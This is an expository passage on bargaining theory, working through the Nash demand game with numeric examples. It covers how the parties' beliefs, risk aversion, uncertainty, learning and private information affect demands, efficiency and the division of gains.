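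Economists call the relationship between F and G in this theorem the reverse hazard rate order. *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) describes it as a standard order that is stronger than first-order stochastic dominance, which makes higher values more likely, but weaker than the likelihood-ratio order, which requires the ratio of the densities to rise. Under the reverse hazard rate order, B still looks tougher after A learns that B's demand won't exceed some limit, whatever that limit is. The counterexample fails this test because, once A learns that B won't ask for the whole pie, B's average demand is still 0.5 under the uniform belief, but B is certain to ask for 0.4 under the supposedly tougher one.

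The same difficulty arises in pricing. Leonardos and colleagues show that a seller may charge less in a larger market, even if high demand is more likely there in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Their seller's calculation differs from A's, and so does the stochastic order that settles the comparison.

### What auctions add to the comparison

The theorem is closely related to a result about first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose the item is worth 1 to A. If A bids 1 − x, it wins when the highest competing bid is no more than 1 − x, and it then keeps a surplus of x. A therefore faces the same problem as in the demand game, with the highest competing bid in place of B's demand. A high bid corresponds to a low demand.

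*Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) uses this kind of argument to study shilling, in which fake bids make the competition look stronger. In its model, the fake bids don't affect who wins, but a losing bidder sees only the higher of the real competing bid and a fake one. A bidder that takes these reports at face value in effect multiplies the true distribution by a second one that rises with the bid. Its best bid therefore never falls, and typically rises.

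In the demand game, the equivalent trick would be to exaggerate B's past demands. Suppose B's real demands are uniform between 0 and 1, but each of A's records shows the higher of B's real demand and an independent fake one, also uniform between 0 and 1. A then believes that F(y) = y² and asks for 1/3, which gives it a true expected payoff of 0.22 instead of the 0.25 it would get by asking for half. If only half of the records are inflated, A asks for about 0.42. Foscari and colleagues prove that a larger share of inflated reports never lowers the best bid. In the demand game, this means that a larger share never raises A's best demand.

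### Risk aversion

A's utility has so far been equal to its share. Suppose instead that A is risk-averse and gets utility u(x) from a share of x, where u(0) = 0. A's belief still describes what share B will ask for. A now maximises u(x) · F(1 − x), and the condition for its best demand is

u′(x)/u(x) = f(1 − x)/F(1 − x).

If A's utility is the square root of its share, a 1% larger share adds only about 0.5% to its utility. A should therefore stop raising its demand once a 1% increase lowers the acceptance probability by 0.5%. With a uniform belief, A asks for 1/3, as B did in the earlier square-root example.

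*On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) gives a general version of this result for first-price auctions. The bidder knows what the item is worth to it and what it gets if it loses. If it prefers a higher bid to a lower one, it will still prefer the higher bid when it becomes more risk-averse. This holds for a belief of any shape, provided the belief doesn't change when the bidder's attitude to risk does. In the demand game, greater risk aversion therefore never makes A switch from a lower demand to a higher one.

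Pease and Whitmeyer explain the result as a form of insurance. Suppose A is choosing between demands of 0.4 and 0.5. If A demands 0.4 when B would have accepted 0.5, it misses out on 0.1. If A demands 0.5 when B would have accepted only 0.4, it gets nothing. By making the lower demand, A gives up a possible 0.1 to avoid getting nothing, which appeals more to a cautious party.

How much risk aversion lowers A's best demand depends on A's belief. When that belief is normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, switching to square-root utility lowers A's best demand only from 0.42 to 0.40. At 0.42, A was already 94% sure of a deal, so demanding less could remove little risk.

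A fallback raises A's best demand. Curello and colleagues show that a decision-maker who gains an outside option always becomes more willing to take risks, because a bad result does less harm. With a uniform belief over the whole pie and square-root utility, A asks for 1/3 if its fallback is zero. If it could get 0.2 of the pie without a deal, it asks for 5/9, which is more than a risk-neutral party without a fallback would ask for.

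The insurance argument can fail if A isn't sure what a deal is worth. Pease and Whitmeyer require that winning never leave the bidder worse off than losing. If an agreement might turn out worse than no agreement, a lower demand makes a deal more likely but also makes that bad outcome more likely. A risk-averse party may then prefer to ask for more.

Risk aversion also makes it hard to infer a party's belief from its demand. If A's utility is x^a and it has a power belief, its best demand is a/(a + h), which depends only on the ratio of h to a. A risk-averse party with a = 1/2 and a uniform belief (h = 1) demands 1/3, and so does a risk-neutral party (a = 1) that expects B to be tough (h = 2). Pease and Whitmeyer point to a similar problem in auctions, where bids alone typically don't reveal both how much bidders value the item and how they feel about risk.

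## When do two parties' beliefs produce agreement, unclaimed gains or breakdown?

If A and B each expect the other to ask for a lot, both ask for too little and part of the pie goes unclaimed. If each expects the other to ask for little, both ask for too much and bargaining breaks down. They divide the whole pie only when the shares they expect each other to ask for add up to the whole, for instance when A expects B to ask for a lot and B expects A to ask for correspondingly little.

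### Adding up the demands

Suppose A has the power belief y^h about B's demand and B has the power belief x^k about A's demand. With an evenly valued pie of size 1, A asks for 1/(1 + h) and B asks for 1/(1 + k). The amount left over is

1 − 1/(1 + h) − 1/(1 + k) = (hk − 1) / ((1 + h)(1 + k)).

The denominator is always positive, so the outcome depends only on whether hk is above, below or equal to 1.

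| h | k | hk | A asks for | B asks for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Agreement on the whole pie |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Agreement on the whole pie |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Agreement, with 1/3 unclaimed |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Breakdown |

Parties who are more confident that their demands will succeed can do worse. When both exponents are 1/2, each party thinks its demand has a 58% chance of success, but both demands are certain to fail and neither party gets anything. Each party's estimate falls to 44% when both exponents are 2, yet both demands are certain to succeed.

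With power beliefs, the leftover also equals the error in each party's forecast. A asks for what would be left of the pie if B made the average demand A expects. If B then asks for 0.1 less than that average, 0.1 goes unclaimed, and if B asks for 0.1 more, the demands exceed the pie by 0.1. The same is true of B's forecast of A. The parties therefore either both overestimate or both underestimate the other's demand, and by the same amount.

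Small errors matter much more when they push the total demand above the size of the pie than when they leave it below. If h = 2 and k = 0.51, the demands add up to 0.996 and 0.4% of the pie goes unclaimed. If k = 0.49, they add up to 1.004 and the parties lose the whole pie.

Beliefs of other shapes can also leave gains unclaimed, even when they are nearly correct. Suppose A and B each expect the other to ask for about half the pie, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each asks for 0.42 to be safe, and 16% of the pie goes unclaimed. With a standard deviation of 0.01, about 5% still goes unclaimed. Believing there is a small chance of a tough demand can also leave gains unclaimed. If each party believes there is a 3% chance that the other will demand exactly 0.6, and otherwise considers all demands equally likely, both ask for 0.4. A fifth of the pie goes unclaimed, although neither party ever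 asks for 0.6.

### How beliefs become bargaining weights

The rule about hk also applies, with one exception, when the frontier is curved. Let x and y be the two parties' utilities at a point on the frontier, again on a scale from 0 to 1, with beliefs about utilities. A chooses the point that maximises x · y^h. B chooses the point that maximises y · x^k, which is also the point that maximises

x · y^(1/k),

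because raising a positive quantity to the power 1/k doesn't change where it is largest. If hk = 1, then 1/k = h and the two parties maximise the same product. They demand their parts of the same deal, whatever the shape of the frontier.

That deal is the weighted Nash solution with a weight of 1 for A and h for B. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, use weights that add up to 1, here 1/(1 + h) and h/(1 + h). They credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with proposing these solutions in 1972, and Ehud Kalai with a much simpler derivation in 1977. Kalai dropped Nash's symmetry axiom and kept the others.

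In the earlier case, A's utility is its share and B's is the square root of its share, so the ordinary Nash solution gives A two thirds of the pie. If h = 2 and k = 1/2, A maximises x · (√(1 − x))², which is x(1 − x), so it asks for half. B also asks for half. A's expectation that B will be tough exactly offsets B's disadvantage from being risk-averse.

*2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) calls a party's weight its "clout" and cites Kalai's result that a weight of 2 is equivalent to having two copies of that party in the negotiation. If B has a weight of 2, the product x · y² is x · y · y, with one factor for A and one for each copy of B. The earlier example of B's negotiator and board, where A's belief was y², has the same form.

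Economists usually attribute a larger weight to some real advantage. Anbarci and Sun describe models in which the weights come from how patient the parties are or how often each can make a proposal. In the demand game, B can have twice A's weight just because A expects B to ask for a lot and B expects A to ask for little, even if B is no more patient or skilled than A.

If hk is not 1, the parties disagree about B's weight. A acts as if it were h, and B acts as if it were 1/k. If h is greater than 1/k, A leaves B more than B asks for, so some gains go unclaimed. If h is less than 1/k, B asks for more than A leaves, and bargaining breaks down.

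However, if the frontier has a corner, the parties can disagree about the weights and still choose the same deal. Suppose they can reach a deal worth 0.9 to each, and moving away from it in either direction makes one party lose nine times as much as the other gains. Then both ask for 0.9 for any h and k between 1/9 and 9. When h and k are both 1/2, the parties now reach an efficient deal, whereas the same beliefs led to breakdown over an ordinary pie. Beliefs matter most when one party's gain is roughly the other's loss, and much less when a single deal is close to the best for both.

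### Which beliefs work on every frontier?

The same pair of beliefs can produce agreement in one bargaining problem and breakdown in another. Suppose A and B are each certain that the other will demand a utility of 0.5. With a straight frontier, both demand 0.5 and get it. If the frontier is instead a quarter circle, x² + y² = 1, each expects the other's demand to leave 0.87. Both therefore demand 0.87, and they get nothing because the demands are incompatible.

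Anbar and Kalai looked for pairs of beliefs that lead to an efficient deal for every feasible set, where feasible sets are convex and scaled so that each party's best outcome is worth 1. According to Nakayama, their main result completely characterises these pairs. He adapts an argument from their paper that shows why power beliefs are so important here.

Suppose the frontier is straight and the parties' beliefs lead to an efficient deal that gives A a utility of p and B a utility of q. Multiplying B's utility from every deal by some t above 1, and excluding any outcome that would then give B more than 1, raises all of B's expected payoffs by the same factor. B therefore demands tq, which leaves A exactly p. The new deal is efficient only if A still demands p.

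The stretch multiplied all of B's utilities equally, so a 1% increase in A's demand still reduces what is left for B by the same percentage. For p to remain A's best demand, that reduction must always lower A's acceptance probability by 1%. A given percentage change in y must therefore have the same percentage effect on F(y) at every y from q up to 1. Only a power function does this, so F(y) = y^h in that range, with h = q/p. Stretching A's utilities in the same way shows that B's belief about A must be G(x) = x^(1/h) from p up to 1.

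Since p and q add up to 1 on the straight frontier, p = 1/(1 + h) and q = h/(1 + h). The shape of A's belief is therefore fixed for demands of at least h/(1 + h). Below that point, A's belief only has to avoid tempting A to ask for too much. The precise conditions on F are

- F(y) = y^h if y is at least h/(1 + h), and
- F(y) < c/(1 − y) if y is lower, where c = h^h / (1 + h)^(1 + h).

B's belief has to meet the same conditions with 1/h in place of h.

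The second condition comes from comparing a greedy demand with a lottery. Suppose A considers demanding x, which would leave B with a low utility y. Convexity also lets the parties choose a lottery between that deal and B's best outcome, which may give A nothing. Under A's belief, the best such lottery gives A an expected payoff of cx/(1 − y), while the greedy demand gives A x · F(y). The condition ensures that A prefers the lottery.

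The exact shape of F doesn't matter at low demands because the weighted Nash solution never gives B so little. The solution is always at least as good for both parties as a lottery that picks one party to choose its favourite outcome, with each party's probability of being picked equal to its weight. Anbarci and Sun call this property weighted midpoint domination. It guarantees B at least h/(1 + h).

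When h = 1, A's belief must be uniform above 1/2, but not below it. For example, A could be sure that B will never ask for less than half, as long as A moves all the probability from the lower demands to a demand of exactly half. If A instead spreads that probability evenly over the higher demands, A asks for too little, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

These conditions guarantee an efficient deal in every possible bargaining problem, but the parties to a single negotiation don't need that much. Nakayama requires efficiency only for the problem at hand and very similar ones. Two parties who are each certain that the other will ask for half of an evenly valued pie will divide it efficiently, even though the same beliefs would not produce an efficient deal on the quarter circle.

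### When does a reputation for toughness pay?

A party that expects a tough counterpart usually asks for less, so B might want A to think B is tough. But in the demand game, B gets only what it asks for, so to claim what A gives up, B also has to realise that A has become more cautious and ask for more.

| A's belief about B (h) | B's belief about A (k) | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
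| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose both parties start with uniform beliefs, and then something convinces A that B is tough, so that h rises to 2. A now asks for a third of the pie instead of half. If B doesn't notice, it still asks for half, and the remaining sixth goes unclaimed. B benefits only if it also comes to expect a softer A. With k = 1/2, B asks for two-thirds and gets the sixth that A gave up.

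B can also overestimate its reputation. With k = 1/4, B asks for 4/5 of the pie, which is more than A has left, so both get nothing. In general, A's belief limits B to h/(1 + h) of the pie.

A reputation for toughness is also worth less if both parties have one. When h and k are both 2, each party gets a third, instead of the half it would get with uniform beliefs. Neither can take advantage of its reputation, because each demands less to accommodate the other.

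### What if the parties learn from the last round?

Parties who bargain repeatedly could correct their beliefs from earlier rounds. Most simply, each party could assume that the other will repeat its last demand, and ask for the rest of the pie. Game theorists call asking for the rest a best reply to the expected demand.

Parties who start with uniform beliefs both ask for 1/2. Each then expects the other to ask for 1/2, so both keep asking for 1/2. Parties at any other efficient equilibrium, such as demands of 1/3 and 2/3, also keep repeating their demands.

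If both start by asking for 1/3, each sees that it could have had 2/3. Both ask for 2/3 in the second round, and bargaining breaks down. Each then sees that the other left only 1/3, so both go back to asking for 1/3:

| Round | A asks for | B asks for | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The cycle never ends, and each party gets an average of 1/6 per round, half of what it would get if neither ever tried to improve on its first demand. The same cycle occurs whenever the first demands don't add up to 1. If A and B ask for x and y, they next ask for 1 − y and 1 − x, and then for x and y again, so when they leave gains unclaimed in one round, their demands exceed 1 by the same amount in the next.

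The parties cycle because both correct the same mistake at the same time. If only A changes its demand after the first round, A asks for 2/3, B stays at 1/3, and they agree immediately. Whoever adjusts first gets everything left unclaimed if the demands were too low, but makes the whole concession if they were too high.

A longer memory doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each party looks at all of the other's past demands and assumes that the next one will be drawn at random from them. The best demand is then 2/3 if the other has asked for 1/3 in more than half of the rounds, and 1/3 if it has done so in less than half. At exactly half, both demands have an expected payoff of 1/3. If both parties start by asking for 1/3 and choose the lower demand in a tie, they alternate exactly as before. Each correctly learns that the other asks for 2/3 half the time, but not that they both do so in the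 same rounds.

Smaller adjustments stop the alternation. If each party moves only a quarter of the way towards its best reply, the gap between the total demand and the pie halves every round. Starting from 1/3 each, the total rises from 2/3 to 5/6 and then to 11/12, and the parties reach a deal every time. But if they start from 2/3 each, the total falls from 4/3 to 7/6 and then to 13/12. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so every round ends in breakdown even though the parties almost agree.

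Gradual adjustment also doesn't favour an even split. Both parties change their demands by the same amount each round, so if A starts by asking for 0.2 more than B, the difference stays at 0.2 and their demands move towards 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

Occasional mistakes can eventually move a group from one division to another, and the division it settles on depends on the kinds of mistakes its members make. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) studies two populations that play the demand game under a "logit" rule, where people usually choose a best reply and make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. It derives which division becomes the norm in the long run. In one version, people deviate only towards demands that would benefit them, and the resulting norm is a new solution that differs from Nash's.

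## What happens if each party's belief must match what the other does?

So far, A's belief about B's demand could be wrong. Requiring both parties' beliefs to be correct doesn't determine who gets what, because every efficient split is an equilibrium. But a small doubt can narrow the possible splits. If both parties are slightly unsure how large the pie is, for example, only demands close to the Nash solution remain in equilibrium.

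### Nash's smoothing argument

In 1953, Nash replaced the pie of known size with one whose exact size neither A nor B knows. Suppose each knows what the other will demand. Let H(s) be the probability that the pie is large enough to cover total demands of s. This probability is close to 1 when s is well below the expected size and close to 0 when s is well above it. If A demands x and B demands y, A's expected payoff is x · H(x + y) and B's is y · H(x + y).

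At each party's best demand, the gain from asking for slightly more exactly offsets the added risk:

H(x + y) + x · H′(x + y) = 0 for A, and

H(x + y) + y · H′(x + y) = 0 for B.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (x − y) · H′(x + y) = 0. Since H′ is negative wherever a larger total makes failure more likely, x must equal y.

An uneven split doesn't last. Suppose A asks for 0.6 and B asks for 0.4. Asking for 0.01 more lowers the chance of a deal equally whichever party does it, but A has 0.6 at stake and B has only 0.4. If the risk is just worth taking for A, it is more than worth taking for B, so B asks for more. If it is just worth taking for B, it is too high for A, so A asks for less. Both are content with their demands only when they have the same amount at stake.

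If the size of the pie is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, each party asks for about 0.46 and they reach a deal 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, each asks for about 0.49 and they reach a deal 99% of the time. As uncertainty about the pie's size disappears, each demand approaches half the pie.

The argument also works when the parties value the pie differently. In the earlier example, B's utility was the square root of its share. B then maximises √y · H(x + y), which gives H + 2y · H′ = 0. Combined with A's condition, this means x = 2y, so A gets two thirds of the pie and B gets one third, as in the Nash solution. With a uniform belief, A reached this split only if it treated every level of B's *utility* as equally likely, whereas here the parties only have to be unsure about the size of the pie.

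### What kind of doubt is enough?

The algebra works for any smooth H, but it fails if H has a corner. Suppose the pie is equally likely to be any size from 0.95 to 1.05. A total demand of 0.95 is certain to succeed, and every 0.01 above that lowers the chance of a deal by ten percentage points. If A asks for 0.57 and B for 0.38, neither gains by changing their demand. Asking for 0.58 would give A an expected share of only 0.58 × 0.9 = 0.52, and asking for 0.39 would give B only 0.35. Any division of 0.95 that gives each party at least 0.1 is an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty rules out very few divisions.

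Bargaining can also break down when both parties' beliefs are correct. If the pie is never larger than 1.05 and both parties demand 1.05, neither can get anything by changing its own demand. To rule this out, very large combined demands must have some chance of success, however small.

Nash only sketched the argument. Abreu and Pearce (2015) formalised it in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* for the full 1953 game, in which the parties first commit to threats that determine their fallback payoffs. According to Anbarci and colleagues, Abreu and Pearce give conditions on the smoothing under which the outcome converges to the Nash solution. They also extend the argument to a game with no final round, where parties who make incompatible demands can try again, whereas in Nash's version they must carry out their threats even though both would rather not.

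Anbarci and colleagues use similar conditions in a model where the parties know the size of the pie, but an arbitrator may step in if their demands are incompatible. The arbitrator picks one of the two demands, and the other party gets what is left. The further apart the demands are, the less likely arbitration becomes. Its probability must fall slowly at first, so that each party gains by asking for slightly more than the other's demand leaves, but quickly when both demands are extreme, so that at least one party backs down.

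As the chance of arbitration shrinks, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution in which each party's weight is the chance that the arbitrator picks its demand. If both parties think there is a 60% chance that the arbitrator will pick A's demand, A ends up with 60% of an evenly valued pie. A party benefits from demanding slightly more only if the arbitrator picks its demand, which happens 60% of the time for A and 40% for B. A slight increase by either party makes arbitration less likely by the same amount, so A is willing to risk one and a half times as much as B.

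### Trembling bids

Nash made it uncertain which demands are compatible, but critics have objected that this approach is tailored to the demand game. Carlsson (1991), in *A Bargaining Model Where Parties Make Errors*, puts the uncertainty in the demands instead. A buyer and a seller each choose a bid, and a random error then moves it up or down. They trade if the buyer's final bid is at least as high as the seller's. They can divide any leftover surplus according to a fixed rule, which Nash's game doesn't allow. As the errors shrink, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution.

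Anbarci and colleagues point out that this result is odd because the party that gets more of the leftover ends up with less of the pie. Suppose A gets three quarters of any leftover and B gets one quarter. When A asks for 0.01 more, it gains only 0.0025, because it would have received the other 0.0075 anyway. When B asks for 0.01 more, it gains 0.0075. Both increases add the same risk of breakdown, so B is willing to risk losing three times as much. In the limit, A gets a quarter of the pie and B gets three quarters.

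However, Carlsson's proof may be wrong. Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, notes that the errors have a maximum size, so a given pair of bids can make trade certain, possible or impossible. Each case needs its own payoff formula, but Carlsson uses one formula throughout. Van Essen concludes that readers should treat Carlsson's claims with scepticism.

Van Essen then proves convergence in a simpler model, where both parties are risk-neutral, any leftover goes to waste and every error between −z and z is equally likely. There is only one equilibrium in which the parties ever trade. For a pie of size 1 and z = 0.1, each party asks for about 0.44 and about 7% of deals fail. With z = 0.01, each asks for about 0.49 and fewer than one deal in a thousand fails. But equilibria without trade still exist. With z = 0.1, the seller can ask for 1.1 and the buyer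 can offer −0.1, a gap too large for any errors to close.

### When one party is less certain than the other

Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2018), in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game*, assume that each party makes exactly the demand it intends but doesn't fully trust its prediction of the other's demand. Each party's belief about the other's demand is the actual demand plus random noise, and each chooses its best demand given that belief. They then let the noise shrink towards zero.

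If the parties are equally uncertain, the calculation is the same as for an uncertain pie. With normal noise and a standard deviation of 0.05, each asks for about 0.46 of the pie. Each asked for 0.42 in the earlier case with the same standard deviation, because both expected the other to ask for half. Here each party's belief must be centred on what the other actually asks for, so each takes the other's caution into account and asks for a little more. This cuts the unclaimed part of the pie from 16% to 8%.

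The outcome changes if the parties are not equally uncertain. Write m for the unclaimed amount, 1 − x − y. A gets a deal, in its own view, if B asks for no more than m above its actual demand. Let Φ_A(m) be the probability A assigns to this and φ_A(m) the density of A's belief at that point. A's best demand satisfies the usual condition, and so does B's:

x = Φ_A(m)/φ_A(m) and y = Φ_B(m)/φ_B(m).

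When the doubts are small, both parties are almost sure of a deal, so both probabilities are close to 1 and

x/y ≈ φ_B(m)/φ_A(m).

The unclaimed amount, m, is the same for both parties, but the less certain party feels less safe. If that party is A, it thinks B is more likely to overshoot by about m than B thinks A is, so φ_A(m) is larger than φ_B(m). A therefore lowers its demand to be safe and gets less, while B, which sees little risk, takes most of what A gives up.

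The effect can be large even when both parties can predict each other well. The table assumes normal noise:

| Standard deviation of A's belief about B | Standard deviation of B's belief about A | A asks for | B asks for | Unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.0101 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

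In the third row, A's standard deviation is only 1% larger than B's, but A asks for about 5% less than B. With normal noise, as both standard deviations shrink in proportion, the more uncertain party's share falls towards zero, although very slowly when the two standard deviations are almost equal. In an earlier version of the paper, Andersson and colleagues give an example in which one party's standard deviation is three times the other's, and the more certain party gets the whole pie in the limit.

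Other kinds of noise lead to less extreme splits. If both parties' noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail towards high demands, but A's distribution is shifted slightly higher than B's, the split approaches a fixed ratio. With a shift of about 0.69 noise units, A gets a third of the pie and B gets two thirds, even though the two beliefs are equally spread out. The split depends on how likely each party thinks it is that the other will demand far more than expected.

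Andersson and colleagues prove that, as doubt vanishes, every efficient split is the limit for some pair of beliefs, and no split is the limit for every pair. Vanishing doubt therefore singles out the Nash solution only if there is reason to think that both parties have the same kind of doubt. This problem doesn't arise in Nash's argument because both parties are uncertain about the same thing, the size of the pie.

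In this model, A would do better if B found A harder to predict. The opposite holds in Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022), where a party sees an imperfect signal of the other's claim before deciding whether to contest it. Noisier signals make conflict more likely in that model, and when both parties make claims, each is better off if the other sees that party's claim more precisely.

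### Beliefs that are correct and still uncertain

A's doubts in the last model were unnecessary, because B made one definite demand that A could have relied on. A's belief can be both uncertain and exactly right only if B's demand really varies. In a mixed equilibrium, each party draws its demand from a probability distribution, the other party knows that distribution, and neither can do better by choosing differently.

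Connell and Rasmusen (2018), in *Divide the Dollar*, describe a case in which each party demands either a or 1 − a, with a below half. The low demand always succeeds. The high demand succeeds only if the other party makes the low one. The two demands pay the same on average if each party makes the low demand with probability a/(1 − a). With a = 0.25, each party asks for a quarter of the pie a third of the time and for three quarters otherwise.

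There is also a version in which the demands cover the whole range from a to 1 − a. The distribution is

F(y) = a/(1 − y),

which puts a probability of a/(1 − a) on a demand of exactly a and spreads the rest over the higher demands. If A demands x, its acceptance probability is F(1 − x) = a/x, so its expected payoff is

x · a/x = a.

Every demand in the range has the same expected payoff, so A has no reason to prefer one over another. Demands outside the range do no better, because asking for less than a gives up part of a guaranteed payoff and asking for more than 1 − a never succeeds.

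With a = 0.25, each party gets a quarter of the pie on average, so half of it is lost. Of that half, 0.36 is lost because the parties' demands are incompatible 36% of the time, and the other 0.14 comes from deals that leave part of the pie unclaimed. The parties lose far more than the cautious parties in the earlier examples, even though their beliefs are exactly right and their average demand of about 0.48 is close to an even split.

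Some of this loss comes from the rule about leftovers. Connell and Rasmusen also study a game in which the parties share the whole pie in proportion to their demands. With demands of 0.25 and 0.75, each party makes the low demand half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.375, so only a quarter of the pie is lost on average.

Mixed equilibria don't determine who gets what either, since there is one for every value of a between 0 and 0.5. A also has no positive reason to choose its demands with the right probabilities, because each of those demands is equally good for it. Mixed equilibria make more sense as a description of a large population in which each member sticks to one demand and meets a different partner every time. For example, a third of the members might always ask for a quarter, and the others for three quarters.

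### Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones

In a logit equilibrium, each party usually makes a good demand but sometimes makes a worse one, and worse demands are rarer the more they reduce its expected payoff. The probability of a demand is proportional to exp(U/μ), where U is the party's expected payoff from that demand and μ measures how prone the party is to error. Each party also has a correct belief about how often the other makes each demand. If μ is very large, the parties choose almost at random, and if it is very small, they almost always choose a demand close to the best one.

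*The Nash Demand Game Revisited* (2000) computes these equilibria for a pie of size 1. When both parties value the pie evenly and have the same μ, the results are:

| μ | Average demand | Each party's expected payoff | Share of the pie lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.170 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.431 | 0.316 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.451 | 0.436 | 13% |

The average demand first falls and then rises as μ decreases and the parties become more accurate. At μ = 1, they make such large errors that they hardly respond to the risk of breakdown. At 0.1, they respond to it but still can't predict each other well, so they ask for less. At 0.05, they predict each other well enough to be less cautious, so they ask for more. The paper describes 0.1 as realistic because estimates from experiments on other games put μ at roughly a tenth of the range of payoffs.

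One party's mistakes can greatly reduce the other's payoff. If A has a μ of 0.05 and B has a μ of 1, A's expected payoff is 0.240, compared with 0.436 against an equally accurate partner. B's is 0.153, slightly less than the 0.170 it would get against an equally inaccurate partner. The more accurate party still gets more, as in the model with unequal doubts, but here it can't gain what the other gives up.

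When the parties' utility functions differ, the demands again gather near the Nash solution. In one case, that solution gives A 0.4 of the pie and B 0.6, and the most likely demands at μ = 0.05 are 0.400 and 0.591. The rival Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, is about 0.42 and 0.58 for these utilities. The paper mistakenly puts it at 0.126 and 0.874, which are the shares that make the parties' utilities equal. The evidence therefore still favours Nash's solution, but much less decisively than the paper claims.

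Nobody has proved convergence in this case. *The Nash Demand Game Revisited* proves that there is only one logit equilibrium when μ is above about 3.84, far higher than any value it describes as realistic. For smaller values, it reports only that no second equilibrium appeared in its computations.

### Small doubts and large ones

Uniform beliefs and small doubts can both lead to the Nash solution, though the two cases involve nearly opposite assumptions about what each party knows. A party with a uniform belief has no idea what the other will demand. In Nash's smoothing argument, each party knows the other's demand and is almost sure of a deal, but the small remaining doubt gives the parties a reason to move away from every efficient split except the Nash solution.

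With a uniform belief, A maximises the product of the two utilities whatever B does. In the smoothing argument, A and B respond separately to the same risk of breakdown, and the Nash solution is where their responses balance, although neither party maximises that product.

Small differences between the parties matter more when their doubts are small. If A's belief changes from uniform to a power belief with h = 1.01, its best demand falls only from 0.5 to about 0.498. If the parties instead have normal doubts of about 0.01, making A's doubt 1% larger than B's lowers A's demand from about 0.488 to 0.476. If both doubts then shrank towards zero with their ratio unchanged, A's share would fall towards zero too.

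The two approaches also suit different negotiations. Parties who have dealt with each other many times may be able to predict each other's demands to within a few percent. Parties meeting for the first time usually can't, and slight uncertainty about the pie doesn't help A predict whether B will ask for 40% or 60%.

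## How do hidden values and stubborn counterparts shape beliefs about demands?

If A doesn't know B's circumstances, it can predict B's demand only by estimating what those circumstances might be and what B would ask for in each case. In the earlier example, the pie is 100 and B's fallback is either 10 or 50, but only B knows which. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to demand anything from 0 to 100. B's best demand is then halfway between its fallback and 100, so it asks for 55 if its fallback is 10 and 75 if its fallback is 50.

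If A knows this and considers both fallbacks equally likely, it expects B to demand either 55 or 75. Asking for 45 succeeds half the time, which gives A 22.5 on average. Asking for 25 always succeeds, so A asks for 25. If B's fallback turns out to be 10, B demands only 55, and a fifth of the pie goes unclaimed.

A's uncertainty about B's fallback matters only because B's demand depends on that fallback. If B were certain that A would ask for 25, B would ask for 75 with either fallback, and A could predict that demand without knowing which one B had.

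B's belief in this example is wrong, because A always asks for 25. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a trade in which each party has private information and correct beliefs about how the other uses theirs.

### A sealed-bid trade

A seller owns an object that costs it c to give up, and a buyer values the object at v. Each party knows only its own number. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analyse this situation in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. In their model, the buyer submits a bid and the seller an asking price, both sealed, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The price is usually set halfway between the two, so the parties share any gap between their offers instead of losing it as in Nash's demand game.

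Suppose c and v are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium,

- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12, and
- the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4.

To see why the buyer's rule is a best reply, start with its belief. The seller's cost is uniform from 0 to 1, so its asking price is uniform from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer bids b, the probability of a trade is proportional to b − 1/4. When a trade happens, the average asking price is halfway between 1/4 and b, which makes the average price paid 3b/4 + 1/16. The buyer therefore maximises

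(b − 1/4) · (v − 3b/4 − 1/16),

and the best bid is 2v/3 + 1/12. The same calculation from the other side gives the seller's rule.

Buyers who could trade bid less than their value for the object, and sellers who could trade ask for more than their cost. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52. They don't trade, although a price of 0.5 would give each of them a gain of 0.1. A buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4.

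Trade would benefit both parties half the time, but they trade only 28% of the time. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the parties still capture about 84% of the available gains, an average of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6.

### What if the values are not uniform?

The power functions from earlier sections show the effect of beliefs most clearly. Suppose the seller's cost is c or less with probability c^h, and the buyer's value is v or more with probability (1 − v)^h. If h is above 1, the seller probably has a high cost and the buyer probably has a low value. There is still an equilibrium in which each party's offer is a linear function of its own cost or value, and the parties trade if v exceeds c by at least 1/(2(h + 1)).

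| h | Gap needed for a trade | Share of possible gains captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 80% |

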